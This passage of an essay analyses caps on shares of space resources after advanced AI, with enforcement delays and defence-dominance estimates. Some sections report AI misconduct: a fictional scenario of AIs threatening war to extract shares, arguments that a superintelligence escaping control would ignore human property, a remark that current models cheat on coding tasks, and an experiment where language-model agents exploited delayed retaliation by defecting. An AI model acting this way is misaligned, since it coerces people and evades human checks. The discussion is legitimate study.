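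This total protects latecomers only while industry on Earth is large compared with industry in space. Once collectors supply 100 times as much power as people use on Earth, Earth's share of the total is about 1 per cent, and the rule works almost exactly like one that counts only claims. By then at least five actors would have to be in space. A rule could encourage this by letting a leader expand only as others do.

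### Triggers and permissions

MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes looser and stricter ways to restrict a grab for space resources. Governments could ban anyone from owning or using certain types or quantities of resources, or require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses them. They could also rely on non-binding agreements or shared norms. The restrictions might cover objects sent into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or other stars. MacAskill says they could be temporary, or could start only after a specified event, such as the space economy growing to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

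That trigger avoids the problem of the first arrival, since small pioneers could work freely, but it leaves little time. An industry at 1 per cent of the size of Earth's economy would match it in fewer than seven doublings, which would take about four and a half years if industry doubles every eight months and less than seven months if it doubles every month. Governments would need to agree the full rule and prepare to enforce it before the trigger, because they could not negotiate it afterwards.

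The trigger also depends on what counts as the space economy. By industry estimates, which include satellite television and navigation equipment on the ground, it is already roughly half of 1 per cent of world output, though almost none of that is self-expanding. Measured by power, Starmind alone might reach 1 per cent of what humanity uses if SpaceX built all of it. Neither figure is a good measure of how close anyone is to self-expanding industry. A trigger based on the first machinery that can copy most of its own parts would therefore be more useful, though harder to define.

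Multilateral approval would let governments postpone choosing a unit or a total, since they would judge each project separately. It would probably fail in one of two ways. If approval needed everyone's consent, one rival could block every project. If silence or a divided vote counted as approval, as on the seabed, large projects would go through by default.

MacAskill also suggests a small clause that diplomats could add to almost any new space law. It would either require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or ownership of anything there, or allow only trips that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because the officials who could object think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades.

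### Release in stages

The US–Chinese agreement that Alexander describes comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a long scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The scenario's epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss who should own the stars. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the team left this out of the main text because it feared that descriptions of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

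One option in the supplement is to hand out 10 per cent of resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on, so that later generations could correct early mistakes. One critic of the epilogue would instead allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through a competition or civic process. The first instalments under the two schemes differ hugely in size. By one estimate, the reachable universe contains as much matter as 20 billion Milky Ways, so 10 per cent of it would equal two billion Milky Ways. The first shell contains roughly ten million stars, at most about one in ten thousand of those in our own galaxy.

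Neither schedule would do much to prevent domination in the near future. The whole solar system is inside the first shell, and 10 per cent of the Sun's output is nearly two trillion times present energy use. Whoever got most of the first instalment could dominate everyone else long before the second one.

A commenter on Forethought's nightwatchman article suggests much smaller steps. Everyone's resources would rise tenfold, people would see what went wrong, and then resources would rise tenfold again. The commenter expects people to reach their shares of a full Dyson swarm after about nine steps, but starting from present energy use, it would take about 13. At one step a decade, 13 steps would take 130 years. Self-replicating industry could grow tenfold in a little over two years if it doubled every eight months, or in just over three months if it doubled every month, so most of the delay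 would have to come from enforcement.

Small steps would also give a cap a better total to work from, namely the amount released so far. Suppose the parties first release 2 × 10¹² watts, a tenth of what humanity uses, and let each actor take a fifth. An actor that already has 20 per cent of the energy used on Earth, and goes to space alone, ends up with just under 22 per cent of everything. If it takes its fifth of each later release while the others stay at home, the excess grows quickly:

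| Released so far | The lone actor's allowance in space | Its share of all energy, on Earth and in space |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹² watts | 4 × 10¹¹ watts | 22% |
| 2 × 10¹³ watts | 4 × 10¹² watts | 33% |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ watts | 4 × 10¹³ watts | 73% |

If the others had used their full allowances, the last figure would be 20 per cent. The parties could therefore allow each release only after several actors have used most of the previous one. This would give a leader a reason to help latecomers build, but it would also let latecomers delay the leader to get a better deal.

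### Shares that owners can sell

The epilogue to *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which claims to space are widely distributed and people can trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy other people's galaxies, turning wealth from before advanced AI into permanent holdings in space. The supplement considers making owners wait before they sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

The critic who proposed the shells compares this design to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. Citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the industry. A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that the same would happen with galaxies, because everyone would receive about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people.

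Whether someone could buy up billions of people's shares depends on the price. The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion. Buying the shares of four billion people at $1,000 each would cost less than 1 per cent of that, and buying them at $60,000 each would cost nearly half. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million a person by 2035, so hardly anyone would need to sell for $1,000. If governments handed out claims while billions of people were still poor, the Russian outcome would be much more likely. A later government could also declare very cheap sales unfair and reverse them.

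A power cap would limit how far resale could go. With a 20 per cent ceiling, no buyer could own more than a fifth, but five buyers could still own everything. The critic wants to ban transfers of shares altogether, so that owners could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. US law already bars people from signing away Social Security benefits and most pension rights, and many countries ban the sale of organs. The ban would block some trades that would have helped both sides. The critic accepts this and expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, even if only to have it mined and the output sent home.

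Very few share owners could mine an asteroid themselves, so they would hire a company with the right machines. If one company operated 60 per cent of all shares for a small fee, it would control the machines, the power supply and the defences without owning any of those shares. A rule against transfers would therefore have to limit operating contracts too, and a cap would have to count resources by who controls them. The Seabed Authority's members have been arguing for more than a decade about how to define control.

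Equal, unsellable shares would also change which countries were near the limit. If a state counted as holding its citizens' shares, India would have about 18 per cent, China about 17 per cent and the United States a little over 4 per cent. No single state would exceed a 20 per cent cap, though India and China together would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its negotiators would have little reason to accept such a division unless they expected to do worse without it.

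### Copies, and grabbing before the freeze

Any rule that gives each person or actor a set amount rewards people for becoming several. This may become easy for digital minds, which could copy themselves in minutes. Suppose 100 people have 1 per cent each, and shares are redivided equally whenever a new person is added. If one of them made 24 copies of themselves, they and their copies would control 25 of the 124 shares, just over 20 per cent. If the copies then made copies, the other 99 people would soon have almost nothing.

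The critic proposes counting clones as the same entity. That works for exact copies but is hard to apply to a copy that has lived separately for 50 years, or to a new mind trained to agree with its creator. Forcing a new mind to be loyal might break other rules, but it would be hard to prove. Drafters could avoid the question by fixing the list of shareholders on one date and making each later copy or child live on part of an existing share. Copying would then bring no extra resources, although people born later would depend on their parents' generosity. Releasing resources in stages makes the problem worse if each round divides them by head, because everyone then has an incentive to add copies or children between rounds.

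If people expect a freeze, however, in which whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives becomes their permanent share, they will grab as much as they can beforehand, take reckless risks and oppose safety rules that slow them down. The supplement raises part of this concern, noting that people who expect a division based on bargaining power will spend the critical years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Something similar has happened in fisheries, where crews that expected governments to base quotas on past catches have caught more fish to qualify for larger quotas.

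Drafters can reduce this incentive by not basing shares on holdings at a future date. They could instead give each person an equal share or use figures from before the talks began. A cap would only partly help, because an actor below it would still gain by racing to reach it. The epilogue also mentions a plan that gives 10 per cent of resources to people who behaved altruistically, but anyone who knew about the plan could fake altruism to qualify.

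MacAskill thinks that without any agreement, "seizers keepers" is reasonably likely, meaning that whoever takes resources first keeps them indefinitely. That would reward early grabbing more than any of these designs would.

### How low the limit would have to be

Stone instead bases the cap on the risk that a civilisation with enough energy might be able to destroy a whole galaxy, for example by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of the laws of physics that would spread at the speed of light. He suggests limiting every actor to less than the amount needed to cause such a disaster, which might be one star system or a million. A single enforcer would hold much more than anyone else, so it could overpower any actor that expanded too far. Stone's estimate of the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation varies from day to day between 20 and 70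 per cent, and he does not claim to know how much energy any of them would need.

The proposal's author acknowledges that the enforcer could become corrupt, its values could drift, or it could cause the disaster itself. Several small actors could also pool their resources, so the enforcer might have to monitor communications and decide who may cooperate. It would also have to be very large. If nobody else may hold more than 2 per cent, and defeating an actor takes ten times the resources it holds, the enforcer needs 20 per cent to defeat one violator and 60 per cent to defeat three acting together. A power cap could not apply to such an enforcer, which would have the kind of dominance the cap is supposed to prevent.

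Stone's alternative is for the other actors to contain a violator together. This gives a way to calculate how high a cap could be. Let c be the largest share any actor may hold, and let d be the resources needed to defeat an actor, as a multiple of its own. If a fraction f of everyone else's resources joins the response, the response can succeed only if f(1 − c) is at least d × c, which means

c ≤ f / (f + d)

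| Resources needed to defeat an actor | Highest workable cap if everyone else joins | Highest workable cap if half join |
|---|---|---|
| The same as its own | 50% | 33% |
| 4 times its own | 20% | 11% |
| 10 times its own | 9% | 5% |
| 100 times its own | 1% | 0.5% |

A 20 per cent cap therefore relies on everyone else joining a coalition against an actor that breaks it, and on defenders having an advantage of no more than four to one. That might hold within the solar system. Between stars, where MacAskill and Moorhouse think defenders probably have a very large advantage, a coalition could not dislodge an actor with 20 per cent. But the same advantage would make it hard for that actor to conquer anyone else, so a breach there would be less dangerous, unless it involved one of Stone's galaxy-wide weapons.

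One fictional scenario shows how a negotiation might produce such percentages. Two AIs with goals of their own threaten a war that could kill huge numbers of people, then negotiate in secret with an AI that serves the United States and its allies. One of the two gets 50 per cent of space, the other gets 25 per cent, and the American side gets the remaining 25. All three design a new AI that runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the deal. The two AIs receive more than their strength would justify because the third fears war more than they do.

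These figures are shares of everything reachable and add up to 100 per cent, so they leave nothing for any country outside the deal. The 50 per cent share fails the test above if defenders have any advantage. The two allied AIs together hold 75 per cent, which would break almost any cap that counted a coalition as one actor. The story is invented, but it illustrates a realistic danger that limits negotiated under threat may simply reflect who was most willing to start a war.

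### Whether inequality matters if everyone is rich

The epilogue treats a permanent class of relatively poor people as tolerable in an otherwise wonderful future, since even they would be very rich by 2026 standards. The practical arguments for allowing large holdings are that redistributing wealth on that scale is politically unrealistic and that people who can trade their claims can get what they want. The usual argument that large rewards encourage talent and hard work is much weaker once machines do nearly all the work.

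The critic replies that space resources would provide more than luxuries. A person gets little from a hundredth mansion, but someone whose mind runs on a computer could use more energy to live longer. An owner of 1,000 galaxies might live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. If so, unequal shares would make lifespans permanently unequal, depending on who happened to be rich in the decade when advanced AI arrived.

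The same premise makes a cap harder to negotiate. MacAskill argues that a country should prefer 80 per cent of a very large pie to an 80 per cent chance of getting all of it. This holds if each extra slice matters less than the last. A leader who values every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, and would accept a 20 per cent cap only if their chance of winning everything were below 20 per cent. Leaders therefore have more reason to gamble the more the critic is right about lifespans.

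A power cap also addresses a different problem from equal shares, because it is meant to stop any actor from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. It could do that in a world that was still very unequal between individuals. For example, five actors could hold 20 per cent each without breaking the cap while eight billion people owned nothing. Drafters who want the cap to pass might reasonably keep it separate from the argument about fairness, which has many more opponents.

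A cap would also leave each holder free to govern its share badly. A dictator with 15 per cent of the reachable universe could rule a vast number of people indefinitely. In the discussion of the *AI 2040* scenario, one participant defends dividing space among groups with very different beliefs, arguing that agreeing to tolerate one another has worked better than religious war. Another objects that people might order their AIs to keep them faithful to a creed forever, which religious communities could never do before. *AI 2040* includes bans on slavery and torture, but such bans would need their own enforcement, and negotiators would find it much harder to agree on what counts as brainwashing than on how much sunlight a collector receives.

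### Would anyone respect a written share?

*On Owning Galaxies* disputes the assumption, shared by all of these designs, that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI. It argues that these rights are entries in government databases and last only while someone has the power to enforce them. A superintelligent AI with its own goals would have no reason to honour them, just as the Spanish did not respect the Aztecs' ownership of their gold. Several AIs might respect one another's property to avoid losses from fighting, but they would have no reason to include humans in the arrangement. Even a kind AI might see no point in preserving the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

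Alexander replied that an AI might instead follow the rules its company gave it, as a good employee does, and that those rules would probably include obeying the law. Companies and governments would then keep existing institutions, partly because their leaders benefit from them and partly because nobody would have time to replace them. He doubted that a chief executive could secretly reprogram such an AI to serve himself, since the safety team, the rest of the company and the government would all have to miss it or go along. Others in the discussion found this too hopeful. They pointed out that current models still cheat on programming tasks, and that a whole company could turn an AI against the public even if one executive could not.

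If the essay is right about an AI that escapes human control, no cap or other human rule could be enforced against it. Its argument is less damaging to the case for a cap if people still control AI. It implies that legal claims would not restrain an actor with overwhelming power, which is a reason to limit power before anyone has that much. The weakest kind of cap would count legal titles to distant galaxies, while one that counted working collectors and factories would at least measure what an actor could use to defy it.

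### Rules that expire

A permanent cap would bind later people who know far more than its drafters. The drafters would have to guess which resources matter, how strong defenders are and whether digital minds count as people. MacAskill's case for temporary rules draws on Thomas Jefferson, who held that every law naturally expires after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation".

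MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of computation, so that its lifetime would match how much thinking had taken place. This would be risky for a cap on space resources, because the cap could expire just when it was needed most. If a law lasted for 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate, and the world's computing power doubled every year, it would expire in less than four years, and sooner if growth accelerated. A calendar date would be safer, though 20 years may be far too long if industry doubles every month.

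Renegotiation also takes time. Talks on a permanent agreement for Intelsat began five years after its interim agreements, and the permanent one came into force four years later. Industry that doubled every eight months would grow 64-fold in four years, so a cap due to expire would have to stay in force by default.

Later generations could also loosen a cap more easily than tighten it. Governments can raise a ceiling or release another tranche whenever they agree to, but taking resources back from an actor that has already built on them might require a war. A strict initial limit therefore keeps more options open than a generous one. The drawback is delay, which would hurt people who would have lived longer or better with those resources. A few decades of industry in space would resolve some of the current uncertainty, such as how quickly factories double and how well collectors can defend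 themselves. Drafters could schedule the first review for when those measurements exist, and keep the release small enough until then that no actor could refuse the result.

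## What distance does to enforcement

Enforcing a cap on shares of space resources requires someone who can stop a violator before it grows too large to stop. Distance sets the minimum enforcement delay, which is the time for news of the violation to arrive plus the time for the response to reach the violator.

### How much a violator grows before the response arrives

If a violator's industry doubles every T years and the response arrives after D years, the industry grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in that time, unless it runs out of local material or sunlight first. The table covers the case where enforcers send ships from Earth.

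| Where the breach happens | Delay | Growth if industry doubles every month | Every eight months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months' flight away | 0.5 years | 64 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Neptune, at the pace of the probe Voyager 2 | 12 years | until resources run out | 260,000 times | 4,100 times |
| The nearest star, with ships at half the speed of light | 12.75 years | until resources run out | 570,000 times | 7,000 times |
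| The Andromeda galaxy, with ships at half the speed of light | 7.5 million years | until resources run out | until resources run out | until resources run out |

Inside the solar system, nearly all the delay is flight time. The Neptune row probably overstates the danger. Sunlight there is about 900 times weaker than at Earth, so solar-powered industry would double much more slowly, and a violator that wanted sunlight would build closer to the Sun.

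Growth during the flight matters because a fleet is only as strong as it was at launch, while its target keeps expanding. Suppose the enforcers have stopped growing because they have reached their own limits under the cap. Let v be the violator's size at the time of the breach, as a fraction of the enforcers' resources. Let f be the fraction of those resources they send, and d the resources needed to defeat an actor, as a multiple of its own. The response can succeed only if

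f ≥ d × v × 2^(D/T)

so the longest workable delay is T × log₂(f / (d × v)). If the violator starts at a thousandth of the enforcers' size, they send half of what they have, and defeating an actor takes four times its resources, they have about seven doublings. That is more than four and a half years if industry doubles every eight months, which is ample time to reach Mars. If industry doubles every month, it is seven months, and a six-month flight would leave one month to detect the breach and agree on what to do.

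Enforcers could shorten the delay by stationing weapons in advance, since a laser already in place could respond within hours. But Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, describes a strict reading of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty that would ban all weapons from interplanetary and interstellar space. Under that reading, a cap treaty would need an exception. Its members would also have to trust whoever controlled the lasers.

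With the same assumptions, a response to a violation at the nearest star could succeed only if industry there took at least 22 months to double, because the news would take 4.25 years to reach Earth and the ships would take another 8.5 years to arrive. If the enforcers' own industry kept growing as fast as the violator's, the violator would gain on them only during the flight, but yearly doubling would still multiply its industry about 360 times in those 8.5 years. Ships at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take 4.7 years. A violator whose industry doubled every month could go from one square kilometre of collectors to a full Dyson swarm in about four and a half years. At Alpha Centauri A, a Sun-like star about as far away as the nearest one, news that it had started would reach Earth only a few months before the swarm was complete.

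Inspecting distant installations would be no easier than using force against them. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's installations after giving reasonable notice, but Haqq-Misra doubts that states could send a representative to an interstellar installation. If a state sent an inspector to the nearest star at half the speed of light and radioed notice the same day, the notice would arrive more than four years before the inspector.

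A violator farther away could also spread to other stars before enforcers arrived. Suppose the enforcers are 100 light-years away and both sides' ships travel at half the speed of light. News of the violation would take 100 years to reach the enforcers, and their ships would take another 200 to arrive. In those 300 years, the violator's probes could travel 150 light-years in every direction, far enough to reach more than 50,000 stars, including the enforcers' own. A violator in Andromeda could settle that whole galaxy before anyone in the Milky Way saw the first sign of it.

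The expansion of the universe sets a final limit on enforcement from Earth. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, explains in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) that accelerating expansion puts all but a finite region permanently out of reach, and that the volume a probe can reach is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed. For enforcement, settlers have to travel out, news of their breach has to come back, and the response has to travel out. Even at the speed of light, all three trips could be completed only for galaxies within a third of the maximum distance (corrected for expansion). Beyond that, either the news or the response would never arrive. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the region within that limit is 1/27, or less than 4 per cent, of the volume that settlers could reach.

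History suggests a rough limit for ordinary government. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the 19th century. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months, about 500 times the distance to Neptune but only a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star. The comparison makes space enforcement look easier than it would be, because Britain's soldiers travelled as fast as its letters, while spacecraft would travel slower than signals. Britain also lost its American colonies despite a shorter delay. The forum post *far coordination* reaches a similar conclusion, that policing might be viable for a planetary or interplanetary civilisation but not for an interstellar one. The delay calculation supports this, although industry doubling every month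 could defeat even interplanetary police if they hesitated.

### Threats that arrive late

If a violator benefits from trade or other cooperation, its partners can threaten to stop cooperating instead of sending ships. Game theorists study such threats with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if both keep cooperating.

Suppose cooperation is worth c a year to an actor. If it cheats, it receives an extra g a year for D years, until its partners' punishment takes effect, and only p a year from then on. Let δ be its yearly discount factor, the value it places today on receiving one unit a year from now. An actor that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year has a δ of 0.95. Cooperating forever is worth c / (1 − δ). Cheating is worth

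[(c + g)(1 − δ^D) + p × δ^D] / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when

δ^D ≥ g / (g + c − p)

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) gives the standard condition without a delay, which is that the threat works only if every player's discount factor is above a threshold. With a delay of D periods, the discount factor is raised to the power D. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) has a condition of the same form for players who need time to gather statistical evidence that someone has cheated.

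The table shows the highest yearly discount rate at which the threat of punishment still deters cheating. In the first case, a cheater gains as much each year as punishment later takes away, and in the second, the cheater gains ten times as much. The delay is the time light takes to make a round trip, except inside the solar system, where it is a six-month flight.

| Where the partner is | Delay | Cheating gains as much as punishment costs | Cheating gains ten times as much |
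|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solar system | 0.5 years | 75% | 17% |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 8% | 1% |
| A star 100 light-years away | 200 years | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Andromeda | 5 million years | 0.00001% | 0.000002% |

An actor that discounts by 3 per cent a year could be deterred in the first case only out to about 11 light-years. Discounting reflects both impatience and the chance that the arrangement ends because of, say, a war or a change of values. Long-lived AI systems might not be impatient at all, but any finite delay would be tolerable only if that chance were also zero. Cooperation with Andromeda would require each side to put the chance below about one in seven million a year, for a period more than ten times as long as our species has existed.

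The second column may be the more realistic one for a power cap. An actor that holds a whole star or galaxy can make almost everything it needs. Its distant partners have little to withhold except information, so it would lose little from punishment compared with what it gained by taking more.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents exploit slow retaliation. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its move every second, but its partner saw the change only after a delay. The prompts mentioned the delay but told the agents only to maximise their own reward. Cooperation fell sharply with delays of 5 or 10 seconds. One agent noticed that its partner had not retaliated, concluded that the partner was patient, and defected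 again.

With delays of 15 or 20 seconds, cooperation recovered part of the way to its level without a delay. Nishimoto and colleagues had given the agents agreeable personalities, so an agent that defected soon went back to cooperating, and the long delay interrupted the cycles of revenge. This is encouraging only for actors who cheat briefly and then stop, and an actor that had seized a star would have little reason to stop. The researchers ran ten short games for each delay, so the experiment is weak evidence about governments or about delays of centuries. They also cite a proof by Fudenberg and colleagues that cooperation can survive delayed observation if players wait long enough before reacting to one another. However, the proof requires sufficiently patient players, which the Andromeda case lacks.

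### Earl and Andy

Forethought illustrates the problem with a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which Andy values. In return, Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl, which Earl values. Both would be better off.

Andy then cheats. Earl keeps making hedonium for about two million years before he finds out and stops, and he receives nothing in return. Andy's other potential trading partners may take even longer to hear about it, so a bad reputation would spread too slowly to protect them. Trading in small instalments would not help much, since each instalment would need its own round trip of about five million years.

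Earl might never find out. From far away, a computer full of hedonium looks much the same as a computer full of copies of Earl. A power cap is easier to check in this respect because it limits an actor's energy use regardless of purpose. Distant astronomers could estimate how much of a star's light a swarm intercepts and how much waste heat it gives off. They would see only the past, but they could tell that a breach had happened.

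Somebody would still have to punish the aggressor. Forethought points out that this takes resources, and that each neighbour would prefer to leave it to others while strengthening its own defences. Settlers at a nearby star could respond much sooner than Earth, but they would bear the whole burden of a war that benefited everyone.

### The case that defenders would win

A delay in punishment matters less if the violator cannot do much harm to others in the meantime. Rob Wiblin, an interviewer at 80,000 Hours, sets out Millidge's argument that defenders would have a large advantage in a war between two galaxies, each with a civilisation that uses all the galaxy's stars. He considers three weapons.

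A laser beam would arrive without warning. By Wiblin's figures, a 10³⁵-watt beam could break up the Earth in about a millisecond, though he says a few microseconds. But an attacker in Andromeda would have to aim using observations that would be five million years old when the beam arrived. It could hit stars and planets, whose orbits are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random.

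Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light could steer towards such targets. But the defender would have time to see them coming, and could make them miss by pushing them slightly sideways while they were still far enough away. Invasion fleets would be the weakest option, because they would have to carry a great deal of fuel to slow down on arrival, and slowing down would make them visible for thousands of years.

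Wiblin concludes that a prepared civilisation could survive almost any attack and that the attacker would spend more than it gained. If so, galaxies would stay with whoever settled them first.

The argument is about galaxies. Wiblin notes that the defender's advantage grows with distance, and a few calculations show how much weaker that advantage is between neighbouring stars.

| | Attack from the nearest star | Attack from Andromeda |
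|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | 8.5 years | 5 million years |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90 per cent of light speed | 6 months | 280,000 years |
| Width of laser needed to hit a spot 600 kilometres across | 160 kilometres | 100 million kilometres |

The last row assumes infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre. Even at the nearest star, a target can get some protection by changing its speed. If a habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker last saw it, it would be about 270,000 kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived.

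Stone guesses that in a war between stars, a defender with a Dyson swarm could hold off an attacker with an equal swarm by using a fifth of its energy, and he thinks a twentieth is plausible. He reasons, among other things, that dust clouds would reveal incoming weapons, that the attacker would have outdated information, and that replacing damaged collectors would take fewer resources than sending weapons across light-years. These are personal judgements, and nobody has modelled such a war in enough detail to test them.

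### Where that case is weak

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned web page, is the most detailed criticism of Millidge. It accepts that defenders probably win between galaxies but disputes several steps in Millidge's argument. It says a laser able to focus on a target in another galaxy would have to be far larger than Millidge assumes. The table above supports this, although the page's own formula gives a width at least a thousand times smaller than the one it states. The page also argues that deflecting a heavy projectile would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for one of a million tonnes. But launching that projectile at 90 per cent of the speed of light would take about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

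For a power cap, its most important objection is that Millidge compares two equal civilisations. Stone's ratio of one to five protects a defender against an attacker with up to five times its energy, but not a defender with one star against an actor with a million. The same objection applies within the solar system, where distances are short and one actor might be thousands of times larger than the next.

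Defenders might also have to give up their most productive structures. A Dyson swarm is efficient because it stays close to a star, but anyone can predict where the star will be. Wiblin's safest civilisation takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, which is less efficient. An actor that did this would be safer but poorer, and one facing many rivals might not be able to accept that loss.

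New settlements are weaker still. Stone expects that a first arrival might have only a few years' lead over the next, too little time to put up dust clouds or other defences. He also expects fights between spacecraft to favour the attacker. He guesses the settlers would stay this vulnerable for about 20 years, until they had built a small swarm. Wiblin makes a similar point about humanity, which lives on one planet whose position anyone could predict billions of years ahead.

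Conquest might also be more rewarding than Wiblin suggests. Suppose an attacker has to spend five units of energy a year for a century to capture a star that yields one unit a year. It would regain that energy after 500 years, and a star like the Sun lasts for billions of years. The attacker still has to win without ruining what it is fighting over. But if it can, the energy it spends is small compared with what it eventually gains. If Andromeda were patient enough to keep its promises, it would also be patient enough to find a long war of conquest worthwhile.

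### An oversized actor that nobody can remove

Strong defences would protect a violator as well as its potential victims. With Stone's ratios, everyone else together could defeat an actor holding at most about 17 per cent of the total at one to five, or about 5 per cent at one to 20. An actor that had grown to 20 per cent could therefore keep what it had taken at either ratio.

But with a ratio of one to five, it could overpower only actors with less than 4 per cent of the total, and with a ratio of one to 20, only those with less than 1 per cent. Larger actors would be safe even without allies.

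Small actors would depend on someone else's help or on a threat of revenge. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that such threats could work between civilisations around different stars. (MAD is mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.) The paper assumes that no defence is certain to work every time, so even a stronger civilisation has to fear retaliation. It also argues that nobody has a reason to destroy a civilisation too weak to threaten anyone. That is reassuring about wars started out of fear but not about wars for resources, since an actor that wants a star may attack because its owner is weak.

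### What a cap would still be for

If the aim is only to stop one actor from conquering everyone else, strong defences between galaxies would mostly achieve that without a cap. Between neighbouring stars, a cap would still help by keeping the largest actor weak enough for defenders to resist. If defenders can hold off an attacker with five times their resources, everyone is safe alone as long as the largest actor has no more than five times the resources of the smallest. A cap cannot guarantee that by itself, so it would have to be paired with a minimum share. Inside the solar system, Dyson swarms and new factories are exposed, so the original argument for a cap is as strong as before.

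Defence dominance strengthens the fairness case for a cap. If whoever settles a galaxy first can keep it, later generations cannot correct an unfair division by force, and the owner would have no reason to give it up. Wiblin expects a settlement phase of a few million years to determine almost all of the long-term division. A cap that took effect after settlement would come too late to change that division, so an effective cap would have to limit who could send probes, how many, and where.

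Defence dominance also gives everyone a reason to race. Forethought worries that actors might waste resources on getting to galaxies slightly sooner, a problem some writers call burning the cosmic commons. Raising a probe's speed from 90 to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes almost five times the energy and increases the volume it can reach by about a third. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the energy needed by another three and a half and adds only about 3 per cent to the volume. An actor with no rivals would gain little from this second increase, but it would get a probe to Andromeda about 23,000 years earlier, which could be decisive against a rival.

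The waste might still be small. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* estimates that launching trillions of 50-tonne probes at 90 per cent of the speed of light would use about 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output over a few thousand years. Racing would waste a lot only if actors burned whole stars to speed up ever larger payloads, and Forethought itself says it is unclear how feasible that would be. A cap would reduce the incentive to race only for actors already at their limit. Actors below their limit would still gain by arriving first, unless the parties had already agreed who would get which galaxies.

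A cap does least against deliberate destruction and mass suffering. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay. A threat of retaliation would not deter anyone who wanted that outcome, and nobody would survive to retaliate. Stone proposes a ceiling against such disasters, but it would be hard to set if one star provided enough energy to cause one. A low ceiling could even increase the risk, because it would divide the universe among more independent actors, any of whom might cause a disaster.

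A ruler could cause mass suffering with less than one star's energy. Suppose settlers reach a billion star systems, and each system has a one-in-a-million chance of falling under a ruler who creates vast numbers of suffering minds. There would be about a thousand such rulers on average, and all of them could be far below any plausible cap. Their neighbours might take years or centuries to find out, and the defences that protect those neighbours from conquest would protect the rulers too.

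## Enforcing the cap before departure and aboard each probe

Nobody could punish a distant colony in time, so the parties to a cap would have to act earlier. They could control who leaves the solar system and send an enforcer with everyone who goes.

### Consent before departure

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose requiring international agreement for missions beyond the solar system. This clause would be easiest to adopt before anyone knows who will be able to launch first, because a government that has already won the race to launch has no reason to seek other countries' agreement.

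The rule would have to take effect early, because a first probe needs far less energy than a Dyson swarm supplies. Accelerating one kilogram to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes at least 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, which humanity uses in about eight hours. Reaching 10 per cent takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in five days. Real launches would waste a lot of energy, and the probe would also need a way to slow down. Still, an actor could try to launch one long before it controlled much of the Sun's light.

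Inspectors would have to look for machinery that can copy itself, because weighing the cargo would tell them little. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no obvious reason why the seed of a new civilisation would have to weigh more than about 10 grams, since two grams of storage as dense as DNA could hold maps of the connections in a million human brains. Forethought thinks that probes without self-copying machinery, and very slow probes, pose no threat. Voyager 1 meets both criteria, since it has no factory aboard and, at 17 kilometres per second, would need about 75,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. Forethought acknowledges that nobody yet knows how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous.

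Someone would also have to stop launches that lacked consent. Stone gives that role to the owner of a Dyson swarm in *3 Stages of Competition for the Long Term Future*, but under a cap nobody would own the whole swarm. An actor with a fifth of the Sun's output could in principle use just over a minute of that energy to launch a one-kilogram probe to each of the 10 billion galaxies that MacAskill and Moorhouse think are within reach. The actors would therefore have to watch one another's launchers and agree beforehand who would disable any launcher that started up without permission.

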